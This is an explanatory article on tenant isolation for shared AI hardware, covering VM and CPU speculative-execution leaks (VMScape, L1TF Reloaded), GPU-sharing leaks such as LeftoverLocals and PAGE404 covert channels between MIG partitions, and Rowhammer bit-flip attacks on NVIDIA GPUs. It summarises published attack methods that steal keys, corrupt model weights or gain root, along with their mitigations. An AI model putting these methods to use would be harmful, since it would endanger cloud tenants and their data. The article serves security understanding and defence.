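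Exclusive use of a GPU strengthens isolation, although the provider still has to clear the card before giving it to the next customer. It also leaves hardware idle. GPU usage was low in all of Bitchebe and Balmau's training runs, and on average it was 27% lower in a VM than on the same server without one.

They quote $24.48 an hour for an Amazon machine with eight V100s, the type of GPU in their tests. The lowest GPU usage, 18.1%, came from training a speech-recognition model in the VM. At that level of usage, a customer pays about $135 for the equivalent of one hour with all eight GPUs fully used. Actual usage may be even lower, because NVIDIA's monitoring tool counts a GPU as busy if any work is running on it, even work that occupies a small part of the chip.

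The slowdown from running in a VM also grew with the number of GPUs. More GPUs finish the training computation faster, but the CPU takes as long as before to prepare the data, so its delays make up more of the total time. Bitchebe and Balmau expect a larger slowdown on newer GPUs, but they didn't test any.

Sharing a GPU between several VMs would reduce the waste. GPUvm, an open-source attempt from 2014, was slow, and Bitchebe and Balmau know of nobody who uses it in production. They had not yet tested NVIDIA's commercial GPU-sharing software. With any sharing method, tenants share the GPU as well as the processor.

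### How a processor leaks data

To avoid spending much of its time waiting, a processor starts later steps before earlier ones finish. When a program can continue in several ways, a unit called the branch predictor predicts which way it will go, based on what happened before, and the processor works ahead on that path. This is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small and fast memory. A program can detect this because cached data arrives sooner. An attacker who can influence the predictions may therefore be able to make another program fetch a secret it would not normally access, and then work out the secret from timings. Researchers published the first attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018.

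Manufacturers and kernel developers have since added many defences. Most prevent one known attack with an acceptable loss of speed but leave the underlying behaviour in place.

### VMScape

In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed that a VM can influence the processor's branch predictions for QEMU, the host's monitor program. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) traces the leak to incomplete separation inside the branch predictor. On AMD's Zen processors, the predictor can't distinguish between code running in a VM and code running on the host, according to the team's summary quoted by Openwall (2025). What it learns from the VM can therefore affect its predictions for QEMU.

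The team attacked KVM with QEMU from an ordinary VM with default settings. On an AMD Zen 4 processor, they read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second, with nearly 100% reliability according to Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape*, and extracted a disk-encryption key as an example. A passage from the paper in Briefly's *VMSCAPE Spectre vulnerability leaks cloud secrets* gives the total time, including the search for the key, as 772 seconds (about 13 minutes). OODA Loop's *VMScape* gives about 18 minutes, but the researchers' own figure is more reliable.

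The attacker in the experiment read the memory of a program on the host, not that of another customer's VM, though some accounts exaggerate the result. Kaspersky suggests that a key stolen this way might help an attacker reach another customer's data, but that would take a further step. The published results cover KVM and QEMU in general and don't show a leak from any particular commercial cloud.

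The researchers list AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 and Intel's Coffee Lake, a processor generation from 2017, as affected. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page also lists Intel's Cascade Lake, many Intel processors from Alder Lake onwards, and chips from the Chinese manufacturer Hygon.

Linux already cleared the branch predictor when it switched from one program to another. But Linux treats the VM and QEMU as parts of the same program, so the processor can go from running one to running the other without such a switch. The fix makes the kernel clear the predictor after the VM has run and before QEMU resumes. If QEMU has nothing to do, the kernel skips this step. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%. It should be larger for a VM that constantly uses simulated devices and smaller for one that mostly computes.

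### L1TF Reloaded

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and the University of Birmingham read another VM's memory in a commercial cloud. They rented machines from Google and Amazon through ordinary customer accounts, with both companies' permission but without inside information. They reserved whole hosts so that only their own VMs were at risk. Both companies confirmed that these hosts use the same hardware and software as hosts shared between customers.

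The attack combines two weaknesses that providers considered under control. The older one, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), has been known since 2018 and affects Intel processors up to Coffee Lake. A VM's memory addresses are translated twice, and the second translation confines the VM to its own memory. With L1TF, a failure in the first translation can make the processor skip the second and speculatively use whatever the L1 cache, the fastest cache in each core, holds at the partly translated address. This lets the VM read data that isn't its own, but only while that data is in the L1 cache.

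Cloud providers responded by clearing the L1 cache before a VM runs and by keeping different customers off the same core. This left a gap on the many processors with simultaneous multithreading, which lets each core run two streams of instructions at once, because both streams use the same L1 cache. One stream can be running the hypervisor while the other runs the attacker's VM. Pausing the VM whenever the hypervisor runs on the same core would close the gap but slow the system considerably, and Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit the short moments when both run.

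The second weakness, half-Spectre, is a common piece of code that checks whether a number is within a permitted range before using it to look something up. While speculating, the processor may do the lookup even when the number is outside the range. This loads data into the cache but gives an attacker no way to read it, so it seemed harmless on its own. The researchers found such code in KVM, even though Google had tried to remove all of it in 2020. They could make the hypervisor load another VM's data into the L1 cache, where they could read it through L1TF.

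On Google's N1 machines, the team used their VM to steal a web server's private key from a neighbouring VM, which would let a thief impersonate the server. The attack read about one byte a second and succeeded in 25 of 28 attempts. It took 14.2 hours on average, though some runs were far quicker and others took days. Most of that time was spent on an initial search, and reading the key took less than half an hour. When the researchers added VMs that kept the memory, disk and network very busy, all ten attempts succeeded in about the same average time. Neither company's monitoring detected anything during months of work.

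On Amazon's C5 machines, by contrast, the team could read some of the host's own data but not the memory of other VMs, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps most guest memory out of its own address space and so can't fetch it even by mistake. Amazon states in Saidi, *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, that customers' data was not at risk and that they didn't need to do anything. The experiment largely supports this, but Hertogh and colleagues didn't check whether customers' data might leak from other places, such as the buffers the host uses for input and output. They also point out that knowing the host's memory layout can help with other attacks.

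Both companies installed a patch for the faulty code in KVM, which should barely affect performance because it changes how KVM handles a few numbers. The patch doesn't remove similar code elsewhere, so Google also introduced address space isolation, which keeps sensitive data out of the hypervisor's reach until the hypervisor needs it. This can slow the system down a lot. teleforce reports in *Linux Address Space Isolation (ASI) Revived with Reduced Performance Impact* that Google's engineers cut the slowdown for input and output from 70% to 13% in the version they proposed for Linux. The slowdown in Google's own cloud may differ. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given.

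The number of machines at risk is hard to estimate because providers don't publish what is in their data centres. Hertogh and colleagues found that 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel processors, and 4 of Google's 20, may run on affected chips. Google's customers have long attached older GPUs to N1 machines, so AI work runs on them too. An attacker would still have to get a VM onto the same host as the target, which the team didn't have to do because it chose where to put both.

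The leak rates limit what an attacker can take. A language model with eight billion parameters occupies about 16 GB, which would take roughly 16 years to copy at VMScape's speed and 500 years at L1TF Reloaded's. But passwords, access tokens and encryption keys are short enough to steal. If the medical company's VM holds a key to the company's storage, the attacker can steal the key overnight and then use it to download the model and the patients' letters at normal speed.

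### What a smaller hypervisor protects against

A smaller hypervisor helps mainly against bugs in its own code. Firecracker, for example, has no simulated graphics card for an attacker to exploit. Amazon is also trying to rule out bugs in the code that remains. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, by Saidi, describes the company's use of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified. Such a proof covers a processor leak only if the specification includes the processor's hidden behaviour, such as what stays in its caches.

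A smaller monitor helps little against processor leaks, because the processor underneath is the same. The faulty code behind L1TF Reloaded was in KVM, which Firecracker also uses, so replacing QEMU with Firecracker would not have removed it. Firecracker also runs as an ordinary program on the host, as QEMU does, and needs the branch predictor cleared in the same way to protect against VMScape. A smaller monitor does contain less code for an attacker to misuse and may hold fewer secrets.

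Agache and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no single layer can stop all such attacks. They recommended several host settings, including turning off simultaneous multithreading, which Amazon did on its Firecracker servers. L1TF Reloaded needs both hardware threads of a core at once, so this setting would have blocked the attack as the researchers carried it out. Many providers leave multithreading on because turning it off reduces the processor's capacity.

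The most reliable protection against other tenants is to have a host to yourself. A customer who rents a machine with all eight of its GPUs usually gets the whole host, so no other tenant's VM is there to attack or spy on theirs. The risk is greater for customers who rent one or two GPUs, or a small VM without any, on a shared host.

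## Dividing one GPU: the PAGE404 leak between hardware partitions

Many AI jobs need far less than a whole GPU. In *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which more than 75% of tasks on Alibaba's machine-learning platform requested less than a tenth of one. They also monitored 219 GPUs at a university for a week. Average use of the processing units was 19.8%, yet short jobs typically waited 47 minutes for a free GPU.

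Several jobs can share one GPU. NVIDIA's strongest method of keeping them apart, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), splits the chip itself into partitions. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) showed that programs in separate MIG partitions of NVIDIA's GH200 can still signal to each other and observe each other's activity.

### Four ways to share a GPU

With time slicing, tenants take turns using the GPU. An administrator can tell Kubernetes to treat one physical GPU as four replicas, which Kubernetes then assigns to different pods. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that there is no memory or fault isolation between replicas. If the retailer and the medical company from the earlier example shared a GPU this way, the retailer's chatbot could use up the memory that the medical company's job needs. The GPU also gives equal time to every process, and a pod can start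 any number of processes, so a tenant can take more than its share by running more of them.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on the GPU at the same time. Microsoft says this makes better use of the GPU than alternating between them. But the programs share the GPU's memory and its L2 cache, a fast store between the processing units and that memory, so they can slow each other down.

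MIG gives each tenant its own processing units, part of the L2 cache and a share of the memory. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) adds that each partition has its own route to memory, including separate memory controllers and ports on the chip's internal network. An A100 can have up to seven partitions. Their sizes are fixed, so a job that needs five of the seven units of computing power and 25 GB of memory has to take the whole 40 GB card, an example Kim, Yeom and Kim (2025) give in *Flex-MIG*. An administrator must clear all jobs off a GPU before changing its partitions, and the change itself took 100 to 120 seconds on their system.

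NVIDIA's vGPU software shares a card among virtual machines. Each VM has its own copy of the driver, and a manager program on the host coordinates their use of the card. The VMs can take turns on the processing units, or each can have its own MIG partition. vGPU isn't available on Arm processors, so it can't be used on the GH200.

| Method | What each tenant gets | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
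| Time slicing | Turns on the whole GPU | Processing units, caches, memory, and the driver if they use containers on one host |
| MPS | Simultaneous use of the GPU | L2 cache, memory, and the driver if they use containers on one host |
| MIG | Its own processing units, cache and memory | Some control hardware, links to the rest of the machine, and the driver if they use containers on one host |
| vGPU | A VM with its own driver and a fixed amount of GPU memory | The host's vGPU manager, and processing units unless each VM has a MIG partition |

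An administrator can also combine these methods, for example by time-slicing a single MIG partition. The tenants in that partition then have no more memory or fault isolation from one another than they would have on an undivided, time-sliced GPU.

### LeftoverLocals

When tenants take turns on a GPU, one tenant's data may still be in the GPU's memory when the next tenant's program starts. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the American security company Trail of Bits, showed that this leftover data could reveal a chatbot's answers.

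The leak was in local memory, a small, fast memory inside each of a GPU's processing units. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 of these units with 64 KB each, or about 5 MB in total. Affected GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so the next program could read what the previous one had left there. An attacker needed only permission to run ordinary GPU programs on the same machine.

Trail of Bits used the flaw to eavesdrop on a language model with seven billion parameters. The last of the model's layers turns a list of numbers into the next piece of text. This list was only about 4 KB, so it fitted entirely in local memory and the attacker could copy it. The attacker also needed the last layer's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which were too large to steal in full. But fragments leaked from the other layers were enough to identify the model, and anyone could download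 its weights. The attacker could then repeat the final calculation and read the answer, with a few missing, repeated or wrong words.

About 5.5 MB leaked each time the model called the GPU, or 181 MB for each question to the chatbot. The attack worked between Docker containers as well as between ordinary programs. The demonstration depended on the team replacing a calculation routine in the victim's software with a more standard one that kept the whole list in local memory. A company with a private model would also be a harder target, because the attacker could not download its weights.

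The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and gave the manufacturers about four months to respond before publishing in January 2024.

| Manufacturer | Status in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Apple | Affected. The A17 and M3 chips had fixes, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip was still vulnerable |
| AMD | Affected, with no fix yet |
| Qualcomm | Affected. A firmware update fixed some devices |
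| Imagination | Some GPUs affected, according to Google. A driver update from December 2023 fixed the flaw |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Not affected, according to the companies |
| Intel | No leak found in tests, and no reply from the company |

Trail of Bits suggested that NVIDIA was unaffected because researchers had already found similar leaks in its GPUs. They also thought most cloud customers were safe, since the large providers rarely let customers share a GPU, but they couldn't confirm this.

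Clearing the memory after each program can prevent the leak, but only if no other program runs first. One set of open-source drivers for AMD GPUs used a separate clean-up program, and an attacker's program could still run between the victim's program and the clean-up. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's eventual fix, an operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears its registers between them. This mode gives up some of the benefit of sharing. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin about a related leak, describes a mode that has the same functions and is off by default.

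AMD later fixed a similar flaw in its Linux drivers, this one affecting the GPU's much larger main memory. The fix arrived with version 6.10 of the Linux kernel, according to AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*.

### Shared counters on the GH200

In PAGE404, the attacker observes how another tenant's activity affects a feature that moves data between CPU and GPU memory. Clearing memory does not stop the attack, because the attacker never reads the other tenant's data.

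The GH200 combines a 72-core Arm CPU and a GPU in one module. The link between them is fast enough for the GPU to work directly with data in the CPU's memory. This helps with language models, whose key-value caches can outgrow the GPU's own memory. The GPU still reads its own memory faster, so the GH200 tries to move frequently used data there.

Counters in the GPU count its reads from each region of the CPU's memory. When a counter reaches 256 (the default threshold), the GPU alerts the driver, which copies a page into GPU memory. A page is the unit of memory an operating system manages, here 64 KB. The program keeps running during the copy and can read the page faster afterwards. Any program can therefore tell whether a page has moved by timing its own reads.

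Nazaraliyev and colleagues first tested how many pages' read counts the GPU could keep at once. Their program read one page 254 times, two short of the threshold for moving it. It then read a varying number of other pages before reading the first page twice more. If the page moved, the GPU had kept its count. If it didn't, the other pages had taken over its counter, restarting the count. Reading about 360 to 380 other pages was enough to use up the counters.

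The researchers then split the same test between two programs. The first read its page 254 times, then paused while the second read its own pages. When the first program made its last two reads, its page no longer moved if the second had read more than about 360 to 380 pages, the same limit as before. The result was the same when the programs ran in separate MIG partitions, which implies that the partitions share counters, since the second program could erase the first one's count.

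Later tests showed that the GPU has 256 counters, in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 MB of memory, so several pages can share a counter. The pages in the experiment also fell unevenly across the eight sets. Both effects help explain why it took more than 256 pages to displace one count reliably. To map the counters in this detail, the team modified NVIDIA's driver, which a tenant couldn't do, but the attacks worked with the ordinary driver and ordinary user rights.

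The counters also keep old values after a program ends, like the memory in LeftoverLocals. In one test, a program read a page 128 times, stopped, restarted and read the same page another 128 times. The page moved if an unrelated program had kept the GPU in use between the two runs, because the driver resets the counters only when a program starts on an idle GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues say an attacker could use this to estimate, to within 5%, how often another tenant reads a region. They present this as a possible extension, and their main attacks don't depend on it.

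### Delays in the shared driver

The second leak comes from the driver. On a GH200, tenants with separate MIG partitions run in containers, which all use the driver in the host's kernel. The driver handles requests to move pages in the same queue as other memory problems on the GPU. Memory operations can also hold locks that the driver needs to move a page.

The medical company's job can therefore delay the movement of the retailer's pages, and the retailer can measure the delay. On an otherwise idle machine, a program could typically read a page another 20 to 30 times after reaching the threshold before the move began. That number rose when another tenant kept the driver busy. Different programs use the driver in different ways, so they produce different patterns of delay.

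Even if NVIDIA gave every partition its own counters, the same driver would still handle all the requests. This leak would therefore remain unless NVIDIA also separated the driver's work for different tenants.

### Sending a secret between partitions

Each leak can serve as a covert channel, in which two cooperating programs pass data across a boundary. In the counter-based channel, the receiver brings a page close to the threshold and waits. The sender reads enough of its own pages to erase the receiver's count if it is sending a 1, and does nothing if it is sending a 0. The receiver then finishes its reads and checks whether the page has moved.

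In tests with random 10,000-bit messages, this channel carried about 8,500 bits a second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits a second and the error rate to about 5%. The driver-based channel reached about 8,100 bits a second with a 4% error rate, but it transmitted the message successfully in only about half of runs.

Suppose the medical company's training job contains a malicious library that has found the 256-bit key to the patients' letters. The company's network rules allow the job to contact only its own storage, so the library can't upload the key. If the attacker has rented another partition of the same GPU, the library can send the key there instead. At 8,500 bits a second, this takes 0.03 seconds. About four of the 256 bits would arrive wrong, so the library would have to repeat the message or add error correction. Sending the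 key ten times would take about 0.3 seconds.

As with the processor leaks, large files take far longer to leak. One gigabyte would take about 11 days and a 16 GB model nearly six months, without allowing for errors. The attacker also needs a cooperating program inside the victim's partition that can already read the secret. If that program can use the internet freely, the attacker doesn't need a covert channel. PAGE404 therefore matters most for workloads that their owners have cut off from the network, such as untrusted code or a model working on medical records.

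### What a neighbour can infer

A side channel needs no cooperation from the victim. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded the delays that various programs caused and trained classifiers to recognise the patterns. Their spy program could then often identify what was running in another partition.

The classifier distinguished 25 GPU programs with nearly 94% accuracy and 20 language models with up to 94%. It reached 89% on 25 standard CPU programs, although these didn't use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the CPU result to a lock on a program's own list of memory areas. That doesn't fully explain how a separate tenant's program causes a delay, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't depend on the explanation.

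The spy also used the counters to tell apart ten small calculation programs, with about 94% accuracy. The researchers had changed these programs to use the kind of memory the counters track. A program that keeps all its data in the GPU's own memory would not leak in this way.

These figures come from a favourable setting, because the classifier only had to choose from a list of programs it had seen before. When the researchers trained it on a GH200 in one cloud and tested it on a GH200 in another, its accuracy for language models fell to 72%, still far above the 5% expected from random guessing among 20 models. That test relied on the burst of activity while a model loads, so a spy that began monitoring after a chatbot had started might do worse. All 20 models were also small, with at most about three billion parameters.

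The spy could also estimate how much text a model had processed, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Longer answers take more time, so the spy detected when the model started and when its process shut down, then converted the time between them into a number of tokens. For one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, the estimate was off by 4.6 tokens on average. The estimate covers the question and answer together and doesn't reveal the content of either.

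A real chatbot would be harder to measure. The experiment used only 20 prompts, and the spy already knew which model was running. The model handled one request at a time and took about 40 seconds to write 128 tokens. A commercial service usually keeps its model loaded and handles many requests together, so the model would not shut down after each answer, and the signals from different requests would overlap.

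The results still show that a neighbour can learn something without breaking into the partition. If the retailer discovered which specialised model the medical company was running, it might guess what product the company was developing. An attacker who knew the model could also choose inputs known to mislead it.

### NVIDIA's reply

Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing them. NVIDIA acknowledged them but doesn't consider them a security issue. It described the leakage as coarse-grained and said that tenants who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers reply that their attacks don't require tenants to share NVLink, because the leaks come from the counters and the driver.

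NVIDIA's description is fair for the side channels as tested, which reveal the type of program and the approximate length of a text but not the contents of a document. It fits the covert channels less well, since they can transmit any secret the sender has. The point about NVLink doesn't address the counter experiment, which showed directly that one partition can change what happens in another.

Part of the disagreement is about what MIG promises. NVIDIA advertises hardware-level memory and fault isolation, and PAGE404 doesn't read or change another tenant's data or crash their program. But customers could reasonably expect a hardware partition to hide their activity as well, especially if they are paying to be kept apart from strangers. If NVIDIA doesn't intend MIG to do that, it should say so clearly in its documentation.

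Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each partition its own page-movement counters and separating the driver's work for different tenants. They also say that existing detection methods would probably miss the attack. Those methods use the GPU's performance counters to look for suspicious activity, but MIG gives each partition its own performance counters, so a monitor in the victim's partition can't detect the attacker's activity. A monitor on the host might work better. Until the leak is fixed, a provider can avoid sharing the page-movement counters by giving each GH200 to a single tenant. If the tenants' workloads still run on one host, they may also need separate drivers.

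### Earlier leaks between MIG partitions

Researchers had found other shared parts in MIG before PAGE404. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reverse-engineered the GPU's translation buffer, a cache of recently used memory addresses. MIG separates the L2 cache between partitions, but all partitions still shared the last level of this buffer. Two programs could use it as a covert channel, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024).

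Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe three further studies. In 2024, Miao and colleagues found leaks that didn't require administrator's rights, through the GPU's memory and its links to the CPU and other GPUs. In 2026, Gu and colleagues showed that some information crosses even the divided cache when programs use memory barriers, which are instructions that make a program wait for its earlier reads and writes. MIGraine (Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, 2026) exploits the handling of page faults, which occur when a program needs data that isn't yet available in the GPU's memory.

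MIGraine is especially relevant to fixing PAGE404 because it worked even when each partition belonged to a separate vGPU. One obvious fix is to give every tenant its own driver, as vGPU already does on other hardware. But the vGPU manager still handles requests from all the tenants, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn, though they haven't tested it, that the delays might move to the manager.

Despite these leaks, MIG still prevents ordinary reads of another tenant's memory and reduces interference between jobs. As with containers, that may be enough for a company's own teams but not for strangers who rent partitions from a provider. Those customers also have to consider whether a neighbour could corrupt their data through the GPU's physical memory.

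### How Isambard-AI separates its tenants

The British supercomputer Isambard-AI also uses GH200 chips. The design that Watson and colleagues describe for its Kubernetes service separates tenants mainly through containers, networks and storage, and doesn't divide individual GPUs. Besides the environment for medical data, the service has to run AI models in closed environments, including for users at the UK's AI Security Institute.

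For the trial, the team reserved a group of machines so that the supercomputer's usual job scheduler would not place other users' work on them. Network policies block ordinary traffic between the tenants' pods, and the numbered domains described earlier separate traffic on the fast network. The data sits in encrypted volumes on each machine's own disks.

The team tested the fast network by changing the domain number at one end of a connection, which cut off communication as intended. They then gave a third container the credentials of a connection between two others and tried to listen in, but this failed because the third container had the wrong network namespace. This was a preliminary test by the people who built the system, so it is only limited evidence of how well the system would withstand a determined attacker.

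The separation had little effect on speed. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds whether or not the domains were in use, compared with 2.22 outside Kubernetes. Large transfers reached the network's full 200 gigabits a second in every case. The network cards impose a tighter limit, because each isolated container that uses the fast network takes one of only three resource pools available to users on a card.

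Giving each tenant a whole GPU would also keep tenants from sharing the page-movement counters behind PAGE404. But if their containers ran on the same machine, they would still share the driver in the host's kernel. Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect that sharing the driver could cause measurable delays on machines with several GH200s, though their experiments were on MIG partitions of a single GPU.

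Watson and colleagues identify a more immediate weakness in their own system. Jobs that use the fast network need libraries from the host, but Kubernetes normally restricts access to the host's files. The team therefore runs these jobs in a part of the cluster where Kubernetes lifts many of its restrictions on containers. They acknowledge that this leaves "a broad attack surface" and undermines the intended isolation, and they suggest rules that would give each job only the access it needs.

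## Bit flips in shared GPU memory: from GPUHammer to GPUThor

Rowhammer is an attack in which a program changes data in memory that it has no permission to write. Researchers described it in ordinary computer memory in 2014. With PAGE404, tenants of one GPU could signal to and observe each other but their data stayed intact, whereas Rowhammer can let a tenant corrupt a neighbour's model or even take over the machine. Between July 2025 and August 2026, a group at the University of Toronto published three papers on attacks against NVIDIA's workstation GPUs. GPUHammer damaged AI models, GPUBreach took control of the whole computer, and GPUThor also took control of the computer, despite the protection NVIDIA had recommended after GPUHammer.

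### How Rowhammer works

A GPU's main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read anything from a row, the memory chip has to activate the whole row, which drains a little charge from the cells in neighbouring rows. Charge also leaks away on its own, so the chip refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. But if a program activates one row many thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to change its value, which is called a bit flip.

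Ordinary memory protection doesn't prevent these bit flips, because it only checks which addresses a program uses. The attacker's program reads its own memory, which is allowed, but the bits flip in a physically adjacent row that may belong to someone else.

Memory has become easier to disturb as manufacturers have made its cells smaller. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory tests in which a bit flip took about 139,000 activations in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and about 10,000 in the newer DDR4. Manufacturers therefore gave the chips a built-in defence that looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed it on ordinary computers.

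### GPUHammer

GPUs looked harder to attack than CPUs because NVIDIA doesn't publish which addresses belong to which memory rows, and a GPU takes about four times as long as a CPU to fetch data from memory. The Toronto team worked out the layout from timing measurements and made up for the delay by using many of the GPU's parallel threads.

GPUHammer tests its attack on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out, with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The assumed attacker shares the card with a victim through time slicing and can run ordinary GPU programs, but has no administrator rights. Error correction, a protection explained below, is off. The attacker first looks for weak cells in its own memory, then releases that memory so that the victim's data ends up there.

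In four of the card's 384 banks, the team produced only eight flips. But one flip in the right place can ruin a model. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that form a number *e*, and ten fraction bits that form a number *m*. For ordinary values, the weight is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

How much a bit flip matters depends on which bit it hits. The weight 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, or 14, and a fraction of zero, which gives 2^(−1).

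| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | About 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which makes the weight 65,536 times as large. Most weights in a neural network are small enough that this bit is 0, so a flip there nearly always has this effect. When the model multiplies an input by the corrupted weight and adds the result to many other products, the corrupted product outweighs the rest. If the input is large enough, the product also exceeds 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. Later layers then work with a meaningless value.

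Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a weight reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%, depending on the model. If the retailer and the medical company from the earlier example shared such a card, an attacker in the retailer's chatbot could make the medical company's model useless. But the attacker would learn nothing about the patients, and the company would probably notice that its model had stopped working.

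### GPUBreach

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), presented in May, used the same type of card, again without error correction, but targeted its page tables, which translate each program's addresses into locations in the GPU's physical memory. The attacker therefore no longer depends on finding a useful weight to damage.

The GPU keeps page tables in the same memory as users' data. The driver initially puts them in a separate region, but once that region is full, it places new ones among users' data, possibly next to rows that an attacker can activate. A bit flip in a page table entry can then make one of the attacker's addresses point to a different memory location. If that location holds another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's program can edit its own address translations and read or write all of the GPU's memory.

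The attack needed few flips. The Toronto group later counted 5.6 flips per bank for GPUBreach and two for GPUHammer. On a time-shared GPU, the team copied the weights of a language model and stole secret keys from a victim using NVIDIA's cryptography library. They also changed one branch, a point where a program chooses what to do next, in a library that many models use for arithmetic. This reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. Comparing the weights with a clean copy would not reveal this attack, because it left them unchanged.

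The attack also gained root access on the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU should confine a GPU to the parts of the host's memory assigned to it, but it has to allow access to the memory where the GPU and its driver exchange messages, which both can write to. The driver trusted the contents of that memory. By altering them, the attack made the driver write to the wrong places in the kernel.

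A machine with only one user is therefore also at risk, because a malicious library in a training job could use the GPU to take over a computer on which it had only ordinary rights. Google gave the team $600, a small fraction of its reward for L1TF Reloaded. NVIDIA told the team it might update its advice on Rowhammer.

TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports that two other groups independently found similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both needed the IOMMU to be off. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* reports that the GDDRHammer team also found a consumer card, the RTX 3060, to be vulnerable. Nobody had reported a real-world Rowhammer attack by that time.

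### What error-correcting memory does

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores check bits alongside the data. When the GPU reads the data, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches shows which one, and the GPU flips it back. If two bits have flipped, the GPU can detect the error but can't tell which bits to repair. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single flip elsewhere, so the GPU may "correct" a bit that hadn't flipped and report a successful repair.

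On these cards, ECC stores 2 bytes of check data for every 32 bytes of ordinary data, which takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB on an A6000. It can also slow programs by up to 10%. Some providers consider this overhead too high. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA recommended ECC in a notice dated 9 July 2025 (The Register, *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, 2025). The advice covered workstation and data-centre GPUs from several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. NVIDIA added that the risk varies with the memory chip, platform, design and system settings (The Hacker News, 2025).

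This was good advice against the attacks known at the time. ECC fails only when at least two flips fall in the same protected block, which is 16 bytes on these cards. A gigabyte contains about 67 million of these blocks. GPUHammer found about 16 flips per gigabyte, and if they fell at random, the chance of any two sharing a block would be about 1 in 560,000. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, so an attack that causes a thousand times as many flips produces about a million times as many pairs.

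### GPUThor

Lin, Qu and colleagues published *GPUThor*, an attack that causes more bit flips than GPUHammer, on 25 August 2026. It activates the rows next to its target about 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer without triggering the chip's built-in defence. They tested it on four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, all from NVIDIA's 2020 Ampere generation. As with GPUHammer, the attacker needs only permission to run ordinary GPU programs, and either shares the card with a victim or tries to become root on a single-user machine.

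| Attack | Card | Flips per GB with ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

With this many flips, attacks on unprotected cards become quick. Finding a usable flip and gaining root access on an A6000 took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

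Some flips also began to fall in the same 16-byte block. If the A6000's flips fell at random, about 98 pairs per gigabyte would share a block. The team found 53 in half a gigabyte, close to that rate. Across all four cards, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips with ECC off. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

The team could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards didn't let customers turn it on. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, and one triple bit flip that it wrongly treated as repaired.

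The detected errors are enough to put the card out of service. On these GPUs, such an error stops every running program, and nobody can use the card until it has been reset. The attack caused about one an hour. Recovery typically took 18 minutes in an earlier study of GPU clusters, and at that rate the card would be unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day. The card also replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spares, and after about 18 hours of the attack, the A6000 marked itself as defective, which might lead a provider to throw out a healthy card.

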